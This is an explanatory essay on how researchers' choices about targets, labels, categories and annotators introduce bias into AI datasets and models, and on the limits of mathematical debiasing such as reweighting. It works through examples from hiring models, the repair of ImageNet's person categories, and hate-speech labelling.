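# How researchers' choices put bias into AI datasets and models, and what mathematical debiasing cannot correct

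## Background: meanings of bias, the steps of building a model, and the methods of correction

In everyday use, bias in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a system gives worse or less favourable results to some groups than to others. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers give a program many past examples with the answers attached, rather than a set of rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its own answers come close to the recorded ones. Engineers call this process "training". It produces a model, which they then run on new cases, such as job applicants, patients, photographs or website comments. People decide which examples go in, who supplies the answers, which answer matters and how large an error is tolerable. Any of these decisions can leave one group worse off.

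Researchers try to correct bias with mathematical debiasing, a set of methods that change the data, the training or the model's outputs so that a chosen statistic is equal or nearly equal across groups. How much bias these methods can correct depends on where it entered.

### Three meanings of one word

The oldest meaning of "bias" is a slant. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace the word to the Old French *biais*, which tailors used for cloth cut on the diagonal, and to the game of bowls, where an uneven weight makes the ball curve. A slant in this sense is not a fault, and everybody has one, because everybody's opinions grew out of a particular life. Ghosh and Wilson argue that nobody can remove such slants from data or a model's outputs.

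Statisticians use the word for a kind of error. An estimator is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from a sample, and its bias is the gap between the value it gives on average, over many samples, and the true value:

bias = average estimate − true value

Suppose a firm wants to estimate how far away its job applicants live, but asks only those who turn up for an interview. Applicants who live far away drop out more often, so the estimate is too low, and holding more interviews doesn't correct it. The error is systematic, but it doesn't necessarily wrong anyone.

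The moral meaning of bias is narrower. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) defines a computer system as biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Under this definition, a systematic error without an unfair outcome is not bias, and neither is a single unfair outcome that forms no pattern.

Something can easily be biased in one of these senses but not in another. A bathroom scale that reads half a kilo heavy for everyone has statistical bias but treats no group unfairly. A hiring model might predict without any error whom a firm would have hired, and so reproduce the firm's thirty-year preference for men.

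Much of the research does not make clear which meaning of bias it uses. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from four leading venues and found that 155 of them, or 82 per cent, gave no working definition beyond a mathematical or technical one. In *Bias in AI systems*, for example, Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) explicitly define bias mathematically. They regard a system as biased if at least one widely accepted fairness metric (a formula that compares a model's results between groups) shows a difference other than zero. This definition has the advantage that anyone with the data can check whether a system meets it. But it requires no judgement about whether the difference is unfair, and taken literally it also counts a chance difference in a small test as bias. There are many metrics, and a model that scores zero on one usually does not score zero on another, so nearly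 every model would count as biased.

### Bias by origin, and design bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, whose framework the 1996 workshop report summarises, sorted biased systems by where the bias began. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system, including the personal outlook of a client or designer. It can enter a system despite good intentions.

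Technical bias comes from the way designers solve technical problems. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an American punch-card voting system whose physical layout and long written directions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. They also include attempts to "quantify the qualitative", which much of machine learning does. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) looks for technical bias in what engineers measure, the features and type of model they select, the labels, and the objective they tune the model to meet.

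Emergent bias appears only once real people use the system, typically because the users or their values differ from those the designers expected. For example, American educational software that rewards competition can disadvantage pupils from more cooperative cultures.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a newer term, *design bias*, which spans several of the categories above. Design bias occurs when researchers or engineers make choices that cause a dataset or model to work systematically better for some populations than for others. Those choices often follow from *positionality*, the outlook a person brings to a task from their identity, background and experience. In the paper's example, an American, English-speaking researcher who builds a detector of toxic comments will probably start from American English sentences. The detector may then miss "presstitute", an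 insult that Indian users would recognise at once, even if the researcher has no prejudice against Indians.

Santy and colleagues contrast design bias with social bias, which already exists in society and reaches models through data. A language model that associates men with "doctor" and women with "nurse" shows social bias, but captioning software that fails to transcribe women's speech shows design bias. They class design bias as emergent, whereas Friedman and colleagues put a designer's own outlook under preexisting bias. The toxicity example seems to fit both categories of the 1996 scheme, because the researcher's assumptions existed before the tool did but the harm depends on who uses it. To correct a bias, it is more useful to know which choice introduced it than which category it belongs to.

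### The choices in building a model

Hiring is a convenient example because employers now use algorithms at every stage of recruitment (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023, *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*). An insurance company, for instance, might receive several thousand applications a year for customer-service jobs and want a model to choose whom to interview.

The company has to define the problem before it works with any data. It might decide that it needs no model at all. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) found very little fairness research on that decision. If the company goes ahead, it must turn "find good people" into a prediction about people, which is harder than it sounds. The paper describes a class of 37 graduate students, all with earlier training in machine learning, who had to specify such a task. In the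 team working on organ transplants, some members wrote that the model would decide who *should* receive an organ, and others wrote that it would predict who *would* receive one. The insurance company can make the same mistake by predicting whom its recruiters would have hired and treating the answer as whom they should hire.

The next step is sorting people into categories. The company's form may offer two genders and five ethnic groups, and its personnel system may label staff only as "suitable" or "unsuitable". If the form has no box for a group, no later comparison can include that group.

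The obvious data source is the company's own archive, but it may hold too few people from some group for a model to find reliable patterns among them. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) calls this representation bias. It can occur even when the sample accurately reflects the population, if the group is a small part of that population. An archive may also be complete and correct but record unfair treatment, which is called historical bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies Amazon's recruitment tool, which marked women down, as a case of historical bias, and adds that the remedies for different sources of bias "are not interchangeable".

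Researchers must choose a target, which is what the model will predict. In hiring, it might be whether the company hired the person, how a manager rated them after a year, or whether they stayed for two years. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents a program for teaching about this choice. The user moves sliders to set how much each of five cognitive traits matters in a "good employee", then does so again with different settings. The program returns two differently labelled datasets and two models, which may treat the same groups differently. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) lists several ways a target can disadvantage a group. The target may correlate with a protected characteristic such as gender or ethnicity, be measured less accurately for some people, or be harder to predict for them from the available information.

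The label is the recorded answer for each past applicant, and the model learns to reproduce it whether or not it is right. When the answer requires judgement, a person has to supply it. In many AI projects that person is an annotator, hired or recruited to label examples. Suresh and Guttag describe two invented colleagues who each try to fix a model by collecting more data on women. The first has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and the extra pictures reduce the problem. The second has a model that rates too few women as suitable for a job, and the extra records change nothing. The second model's labels were recruiters' ratings, a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for actual ability, so more ratings from the same recruiters only repeated the same judgement.

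Features are the facts about each applicant that the model may use, such as qualifications, past employers and postcode. Leaving out a sensitive attribute such as gender may not remove its influence, because other features often carry much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees (models that sort cases through a series of questions) with and without the sensitive attribute, and measured the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Removing the attribute cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points on Dutch census data, but on American income data the gap barely changed, going from 16.5 to 16.7 points.

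After training, the model gives each applicant a score, and the company needs a threshold above which it offers an interview. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) distinguishes the prediction, here the score, from the decision rule, here the threshold. The distinction matters because the company can change who gets an interview by changing the rule, without altering the model.

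The company also chooses how to test the model. If the model is right about 95 per cent of 900 applicants from one group and 60 per cent of 100 from another, its overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent, and a company that looks only at the total will not notice the difference between the groups. The last step is use, when recruiters may treat a rough score as a precise ranking, or a branch in another country may adopt a model fitted to applicants in the home country. The people the model helps to select then become training examples for the next version.

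Black and colleagues screened about 1,000 papers on algorithmic fairness and found that the roughly 300 that dealt with an identifiable step of building a model concentrated on statistical modelling. They argue that, in practice, fixing bias often means only enforcing one somewhat arbitrary metric.

### Counting errors

Nearly all fairness metrics begin with a confusion matrix, a table with four cells. In the hiring example, the model predicts whether an applicant is suitable for the job, and a positive prediction means an interview. A true positive is a suitable applicant whom the model selects, and a false negative is a suitable applicant it rejects. A false positive is an unsuitable applicant it selects, and a true negative is an unsuitable applicant it rejects. Here are invented results for 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B.

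| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 24 | 8 |
| False negatives | 6 | 2 |
| False positives | 6 | 6 |
| True negatives | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** |
| Flag rate | 50% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 43% |
| False positive share | 10% | 15% |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property. It is 50 per cent in group A (30 of 60) and 25 per cent in group B (10 of 40). The other measures also divide one count by another.

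- Flag rate: everyone the model selects, divided by the whole group. For B, 14/40.
- True positive rate: selected suitable people, divided by all suitable people. For B, 8/10.
- False positive rate: selected unsuitable people, divided by all unsuitable people. For B, 6/30.
- False discovery rate: selected unsuitable people, divided by everyone selected. For B, 6/14.
- False positive share: selected unsuitable people, divided by the whole group. For B, 6/40.

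The false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators.

Whether this model is fair depends on the metric. A suitable applicant has an 80 per cent chance of an interview in either group, and an unsuitable one has a 20 per cent chance. Yet 43 per cent of the B applicants who reach an interview are unsuitable, against 20 per cent of the A applicants, and a recruiter who notices this may begin to distrust B's candidates in general. The flag rates also differ by 15 points. These gaps arise because the base rates differ, and an imperfect model then cannot in general satisfy every metric at once. This conflict arose in practice with Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

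Which error matters most depends on the setting. In hiring, applicants mainly object to false negatives. False negatives are also the main concern in medical screening, where a missed case may be fatal, but in a fraud investigation the people with a grievance are the false positives, who were wrongly flagged. The table is also limited in the same way as real companies' records, because "suitable" means only that somebody recorded the person as suitable, and nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

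### Three families of correction

Suresh and Guttag group correction methods by whether they act on the data before training, the model during training, or its outputs afterwards.

Methods that act before training change the training data. Kamiran and Calders describe one they call massaging, which relabels some rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted and the same number of accepted members of the favoured group as rejected, starting with the borderline cases. Another of their methods duplicates some examples and drops others. A third, reweighting, leaves every record unchanged but gives some more weight than others.

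During training, engineers can change what the program tries to minimise. Ordinarily that is some measure of prediction error. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the engineers will give up for a smaller gap. At zero, the gap has no effect on the program. No calculation gives the right value, so somebody has to choose one.

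Corrections after training leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs, most simply by giving each group its own threshold. In the example in the table above, the company could lower the threshold for B until it interviews six more people, which would bring both flag rates to 50 per cent. Only two of the B applicants it had passed over are suitable, so at least four of the six added would be false positives.

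Separate thresholds also require the company to use group membership when it makes each decision, which may be illegal. Partly for that reason, Kamiran and Calders ruled this out for their own methods. Black and colleagues describe a case from 2020, when the American lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation of Upstart's lending model. The investigators used none of the published fairness algorithms, apparently because of legal worries about protected attributes. Instead, they trained models on many different subsets of features to look for a less discriminatory model. They found a candidate that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model.

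### Reweighting, worked through

Reweighting deserves a closer look because it is simple and common. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) includes it among four widely studied methods for correcting data before training, and the software toolkit AIF360 offers it ready-made. The standard formula, from Kamiran and Calders, gives every example a weight that depends only on its group and its label:

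weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

P is a share of the dataset. The numerator is the share of examples that would have this group and this label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually has both. A combination gets a weight above 1 if it is rarer than it would be under independence, and below 1 if it is more common.

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 past applicants, 60 belong to group A and 40 to group B. Thirty people in group A and 10 in group B have a positive label ("hired"), so 40 per cent of all labels are positive.

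- A, positive: 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.30 = 0.8
- A, negative: 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.30 = 1.2
- B, positive: 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.10 = 1.6
- B, negative: 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.30 = 0.8

Multiplying each count by its weight gives group A 30 × 0.8 = 24 positives and 30 × 1.2 = 36 negatives, which still total 60. Group B has 10 × 1.6 = 16 positives and 30 × 0.8 = 24 negatives, which still total 40. Both groups are now 40 per cent positive. Massaging would reach the same figure by relabelling six people in each group. In training, a mistake about a hired B applicant counts twice as much as a mistake about a rejected B applicant.

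Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, calculate the exact effect on predictions for logistic regression, a standard model that outputs a probability, when group membership is one of its features. If the sample is large and the model has the right form, reweighting shifts each group's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "yes" to the chance of "no") by the log-odds of the overall positive rate minus the log-odds of the group's own rate. With the numbers above, this doubles the odds for everyone in B and multiplies the odds for everyone in A by two-thirds. A B applicant whom the model would have put at 40 per cent rises to 57, and an A applicant at 55 per cent falls to 45, so a threshold of 50 per cent now selects the B applicant instead of the A applicant. The smaller group's odds shift further because the overall rate is closer to the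 larger group's rate.

Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee that the model will flag the groups at equal rates, since the groups may still differ in their other features. Small samples are also a problem. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the formula with ten applicants, where four of the five men and two of the five women were hired. The one rejected man receives a weight of 2, so anything peculiar about him counts double.

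A more basic limitation is that the formula takes the groups and labels as given, because it uses only four counts. If the company's form merged two communities into group B, the formula gives both the same weights, even if recruiters had favoured one and turned away the other. If recruiters rejected a capable B applicant out of prejudice, that person stays in the data as a negative example with a weight of 0.8, while the ten B applicants whom the same recruiters liked are given more weight. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the original labels, but conceded that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced those labels.

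Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 populations of 10,000 people each, with labels that were correct by construction. In one setting, a medical condition affected 13.5 per cent of a minority that made up a fifth of the population, and 10 per cent of the majority. Reweighting brought the rates at which the model flagged people in the two groups closer together, but it raised the share of true cases missed in the minority from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the increase.

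Reweighting can help when the labels are faulty. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which American clinics screen for and treat less often in mothers from ethnic minorities. Medical records may therefore show fewer cases among these mothers than there really are. Reweighting would then raise their predicted risk, possibly towards its true level. Developers have to find out how the clinics produced the records to know whether the labels are faulty.

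## ImageNet: how the choice of categories built judgements into a dataset

Reweighting starts from categories that somebody has already chosen. In ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, many of the categories were themselves flawed. Computer scientists at Princeton University introduced it in 2009 for training and testing programs that recognise objects, and it became one of the most influential datasets in AI. Most researchers used only the 1,000 categories, out of 21,841, chosen for an annual contest called the ImageNet Challenge. Three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full dataset had 2,832 categories of people, with about 1.2 million photographs.

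### From dictionary to dataset

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a "synset" (synonym set), such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh", and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. This gave the team a ready-made list of image categories. But WordNet also contains slurs, which nobody should apply, and words such as "philanthropist", which nobody could apply to a person from a photograph alone. Using all these nouns as image categories meant treating a "failure" or a "kleptomaniac" as a kind of person with a typical look, much as a husky is a kind of dog. The team removed every synset whose definition described it as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but WordNet's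 compilers had not marked all the insults.

The ImageNet team collected the photographs through search engines. For each synset, they searched for all the synonyms, sometimes added a word from the broader category (for "whippet", also "whippet dog"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches returned over 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average, of which only about one in ten was correct. Search engines also favoured the most distinctive pictures. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Bahamian", for which ImageNet's pictures mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

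More than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then went through over 160 million candidate pictures and decided which to keep. Each worker saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the ones that contained the thing defined. At least ten workers voted on each picture in a sample from every category, and the team used these votes to estimate how reliable a given set of votes was. Two votes for and one against meant 85 per cent confidence for "cat" but only 68 per cent for "Burmese cat", so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. For some synsets no picture won a majority, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that the concept was hard to illustrate with pictures.

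This safeguard was too weak for categories of people. Yang and colleagues say that workers tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing, and that with so many candidates, workers were likely to approve a few wrongly. If they wrongly approved 1 per cent of 10,000 candidate photographs of philanthropists, the category would still contain 100 photographs. Nobody asked the workers whether the category made sense. Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7 per cent of the labels they checked were correct, but they checked only mammals and vehicles. Their 2009 paper covered twelve branches of WordNet, including birds, furniture and fruit but not people, and the team later applied the same method to people.

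### Crawford and Paglen's criticism

The person categories received little public attention until September 2019, when the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published the essay *Excavating AI*. They argue that a dataset like ImageNet carries political assumptions in its hierarchy, its categories and each labelled picture. The hierarchy divided "adult body" into male and female only, and placed "hermaphrodite" under "sensualist" and "bisexual". The categories included "bad person", "loser" and "nonperson". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face does not show their academic rank. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser", and a young woman on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac".

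Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see which category the model assigned them. Another objection was that ImageNet's creators had taken selfies and holiday photographs from the web without the knowledge or consent of the people in them.

They conclude that there is "no easy technical 'fix'", whether by deleting offensive terms or by equalising the numbers for each skin tone. In their view, anyone who collects and labels pictures of people is deciding who gets to define other people.

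The examples leave little doubt that many of the labels were indefensible. They are weaker evidence that the labels caused harm in use, because most researchers never trained on these categories, and Crawford and Paglen built ImageNet Roulette specifically to expose them. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), a reply to the essay, objects that it groups datasets under the single heading of "training set" although they differ greatly in origin, purpose, copyright and consent. This is a fair objection to the essay's general claims, but it does not justify ImageNet's person categories.

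### The repair

Yang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original dataset, began their repair in September 2018, a year before the essay appeared. They started with offensive words. Twelve graduate students from four countries read all 2,832 person categories and marked each as offensive in any context, sensitive (likely to offend if someone applied it wrongly) or safe. They were told to mark a word as unsafe if in doubt. They judged 1,593 categories unsafe, 438 of them offensive and 1,155 sensitive. Most of the rejected words were not slurs. They included ordinary words such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", which the students thought unsuitable as labels for a stranger's photograph.

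Some harmless words, such as "epidemiologist", describe something that a photo can't show. The team therefore asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily they could form a mental image of each remaining category. The median score was 2.60. The team recommended keeping only categories that scored at least 4.

| Stage | Categories of people | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
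| Without unsafe categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without categories that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The ratings measured whether a word brings an image to mind, as a proxy for whether a photograph can show that the word applies. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing visible separates daughters from other women. Unfamiliar words scored low, so "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36.

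Yang and colleagues also trained a model to tell 143 of the safe categories apart. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on categories that were easy to picture and 53.0 per cent on the others, but the correlation between accuracy and ease of picturing was weak (0.23). High accuracy also does not prove that a category makes sense. One of the model's best results, 89 per cent, was for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, but many of the pictures in that category showed ancient artefacts, which look nothing like photographs of people.

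The last part of the repair dealt with the unequal representation of people by gender, skin colour and age. The team took 100 pictures from each of the 139 remaining categories that had enough, and paid workers to label these traits in the people shown. On average, the workers labelled skin colour as "dark" in only 6.2 per cent of pictures, but in the "rapper" category they did so in 66.4 per cent.

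Yang and colleagues proposed a web tool that would delete pictures of over-represented groups until a category reached the proportions a user requested, such as equal numbers of men and women or the shares in a census. To stop users from working out how annotators had labelled the deleted pictures, the tool would also drop a tenth of the smaller group. From 80 pictures of men and 20 of women, it would keep 18 of each and discard 64, whereas reweighting would have kept all 100. The tool could balance gender in 131 categories, skin colour in 117 and age in 81, but only one attribute at a time, because balancing two would have left too few pictures.

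In March 2021, the ImageNet team announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories (ImageNet, 2021). This left 130, compared with 158 in the paper. The announcement did not mention the balancing tool, and the 1,000 contest categories did not change. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the planned removals as a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" would go. They also warned in their essay that people would keep using copies they had already downloaded, and that deleting the originals would make it harder to trace where a model's assumptions came from.

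### Labelling people by their appearance

Deleting pictures can equalise the number of people in each group, but Yang and colleagues first had to decide who belonged to which group, using only the photographs. They started with the characteristics that American anti-discrimination law protects and kept skin colour, gender and age, the three they considered visible. Their tool therefore could not correct imbalances in religion, disability or national origin. Annotators chose between "male", "female" and "unsure", between light, medium and dark skin (a stand-in for race), and between four age bands.

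To check the annotators, the team mixed in pictures that it had already labelled itself and scored each answer:

score = labels that both the annotator and the team chose / labels that either chose

Suppose a picture shows a dark-skinned woman and a light-skinned girl. The correct labels are dark, light, female, adult and child. An annotator who takes the girl for an adult leaves out "child" and scores 4/5, or 0.8. The team discarded the work of anyone who averaged below 0.5. The test compares annotators' answers only with the researchers' own, so it cannot show whether the people in the photographs would agree.

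Yang and colleagues acknowledged this by calling their label "perceived gender". They did not publish the labels for individual pictures, because a wrong one could distress the person shown. Without those labels, other researchers cannot compare a model's error rates between groups.

Whether appearance is good enough depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a face detector misses dark-skinned people can reasonably use perceived skin colour, since the detector also relies only on the picture. Perceived gender is a much weaker guide to how well a dataset represents transgender people. Balancing also doesn't change what the remaining pictures show. Yang and colleagues note that pictures labelled "beekeeper" mostly show people with bees and pictures labelled "mother" mostly show women holding children, because those are the pictures that search engines return.

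### Why curators want fixed categories

Dataset builders have a good reason to settle the categories in advance. If two teams test their models on different categories, their scores don't show which model is better. Deng and colleagues wanted ImageNet to provide shared material for training and testing, and the ImageNet contest did so. Accuracy on its categories rose from 71.8 to 97.3 per cent by 2017. When a University of Toronto team won easily in 2012 with a convolutional neural network, the size of the improvement was clear because all the entrants had used the same labels.

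This is an argument for having a fixed scheme, but it doesn't justify any particular one. The contest used only three categories of people, so it didn't need the other 2,829, and the maintainers could delete 2,702 of them without affecting any contest result. Correcting the contest categories would be harder, because scores from before and after the change would not be comparable.

### What 113 datasets reveal about the field

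Other computer-vision datasets also leave such choices unexplained. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, studied the documentation of 113 of them, published in 114 papers. They started with a collection of 487 datasets and took the 13 cited more than 4,000 times, plus a random sample of 100 others spread across datasets of faces, bodies and other things. They coded 95 variables, such as who the annotators were, and then grouped the passages in which creators expressed what they valued. They concluded that the field favours one value over the other in each of four pairs.

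| Favoured | Neglected | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care: slower work, with attention to consent and pay | 5 of 100 datasets with human subjects mentioned an ethics review |
| Universality | Contextuality: building for a particular place or use | Creators rarely discussed where in the world their pictures of objects came from |
| Impartiality | Positionality: stating whose outlook shaped the data | 5 of 63 papers that used human annotators described their demographics |
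| Model work | Data work: documenting and maintaining the dataset | 97 of 114 papers also presented a new algorithm |

One team wanted photographs of faces before and after plastic surgery, but people would not share them for privacy reasons, so the team took the pictures from the web. Scheuerman and colleagues argue that dataset creators who seek impartiality treat an annotator's outlook as a source of error when it could be a reason for trust. They praise the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of faces for testing gender classifiers, for reporting that a dermatologist supplied its reference labels.

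The counts are firmer evidence than the four pairs. Scheuerman and colleagues checked samples of each other's coding but did not calculate a formal rate of agreement, and they accept that vision researchers might describe their own values differently. Papers also include only what their authors chose to write down. If a paper doesn't mention consent, someone would have to interview the dataset's curators to find out whether they had considered it.

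### Datasets that ask the people in them

In some newer datasets, the people pictured describe themselves. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. The participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. They gave consent, received at least the local minimum wage and can withdraw their pictures at any time without losing the money. The team compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets and found a mention of consent in only four.

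Fuller descriptions can also change how a developer fixes a bias. Three models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she/her". Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore make the model more robust to changes of hairstyle, rather than collect more pictures of women.

FHIBE still depends on categories. Its six pronoun categories and 20 ancestry subregions, combined with age and skin tone, produce 1,234 groups. The median group has nine pictures, too few for a reliable test. Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) adds that nobody can verify attributes such as age and pronouns, and that participants had to pass a short English test and could not live in mainland China or in four American states.

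FHIBE's terms of use allow developers to test models on it but not to train them on it, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. Its pictures cost an average of $10.75 each, before legal work and quality checks. At that price, replacing a training set the size of ImageNet would cost about $150 million.

Researchers still follow most of the older practices. *MoLE* (2024) presents over a million pictures of people from websites, reports the share of each racial group to two decimal places, and bases its claim of ethical compliance on the pictures' public-domain licences. Xiang and colleagues consider it a mistake to assume that an open licence settles questions of privacy. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) studies bias in models that handle both pictures and text. It uses FairFace, a dataset in which annotators sorted 108,501 photographs into seven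 racial groups and two genders.

*ImageAttributionBench* (2026) uses an automatic FairFace detector of race and gender to choose a balanced set of faces. Yang and colleagues had decided against using even a simple face detector for their count, because a detector that found some groups' faces more easily than others' would have distorted the result.

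## Hate-speech and social-norm datasets: whose judgements the labels record

The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures of Burmese cats could make mistakes because each animal either was a Burmese cat or wasn't, but no comparable fact settles whether a comment is hateful. Readers disagree, often for good reason, yet a dataset for training a hate-speech detector usually stores a single label for each comment. Engineers call such labels "ground truth", which Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, describe as a construct of human consensus. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that researchers usually treat disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote or a statistical equivalent.

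### How a majority vote removes a minority reading

Suppose a website pays five people to mark comments as hateful (H) or not (N). Three belong to group A and two to group B.

| Comment | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| 2 | N | N | N | H | H | N |
| 3 | N | N | N | H | H | N |
| 4 | N | H | N | N | N | N |

Comment 4 is harmless, and A2 clicked the wrong button. Majority voting corrects most slips of this kind. If five people each make independent mistakes on 20 per cent of comments, the majority is wrong on about 6 per cent.

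Comments 2 and 3 contain an insult that only B readers know. The two B annotators labelled them correctly, but the three A annotators will outvote them on every comment that contains the insult, however many comments the site collects. A model trained on the majority labels in the last column will learn that the insult is harmless. Reweighting can't recover the B annotators' votes, because it uses only the stored labels.

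### Asking the question again in 87 countries

In their study of design bias, Santy and colleagues measured whose judgements two datasets record. Social Chemistry labels everyday conduct, such as "telling a woman what to do", by how acceptable it is. Dynahate labels statements as hate speech or not. The researchers took 300 items from each, looking for ones likely to divide opinion, and put them on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn how their answers compare with other people's. There, 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 11,294 answers about acceptability and 5,005 about hate speech.

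For each demographic group, the team averaged the answers to each item and calculated the correlation (Pearson's r) between these averages and the dataset's labels. A correlation of 1 means that plotting the averages against the labels gives a straight upward line, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. The team also calculated the correlation between each group's averages and the outputs of five models, including GPT-4.

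| Volunteers | Social Chemistry | GPT-4 on acceptability | Dynahate | GPT-4 on hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in an English-speaking country | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Lived longest in a "Confucian" (East Asian) country | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Lived longest in an "African Islamic" country | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
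| Other native language | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| White | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The labels in both datasets matched the judgements of White, college-educated, English-speaking volunteers well, and those of non-binary people less well than those of men or women. The models followed this pattern less consistently. GPT-4's hate-speech labels were about equally close to the judgements of White and Black volunteers. Scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of comments, correlated less with White volunteers' judgements (0.29) than with those of any other ethnic group.

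Group size probably explains some of the gaps. People from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 answers about acceptability, or about 28 per item, while people from African Islamic countries gave 316, or about one per item. An average of 28 opinions is much steadier than one person's opinion, and steadier numbers produce higher correlations, so a gap would appear even if the two groups thought alike. Size can't explain everything, since volunteers from Confucian countries gave fewer than two answers per item and still reached a correlation of 0.75. But results for the smallest groups are erratic. Dynahate's correlation with residents of West and South Asia was 0.77, higher than for English-speaking countries, based on 21 answers.

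The volunteers also chose to take part and needed internet access, so they don't represent their countries. Santy and colleagues used demographic traits to stand in for people's outlook, although people who share a trait often disagree. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, volunteers from English-speaking countries scored only 0.51 for agreement with each other on acceptability and 0.40 on hate speech.

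### Newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 more recent open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on how offensive, polite or intimate a text is. They compared each model's spread of probability over a five-point scale with the spread of answers from each group of annotators:

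similarity = 1 − (distance between the two distributions / 4)

The distance is the amount of probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. When the prompt mentioned no identity, the models were generally closest to White and college-educated annotators. Among models trained to follow instructions, similarity was on average 0.047 higher for White than for Black annotators, which is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step. Similarity was almost equal for men and women. For these models, the order of the groups stayed the same when the team matched the number of annotators per text, so group size doesn't explain the order.

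Other research suggests that the pattern is less regular. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) compared models with about 220,000 human annotations from five datasets of offensive language. The effect of race varied between datasets, and the text's difficulty and the individual annotator's sensitivity accounted for more of the variation than demographic traits. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that different models are closest to different groups. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model has the same slant as the last one.

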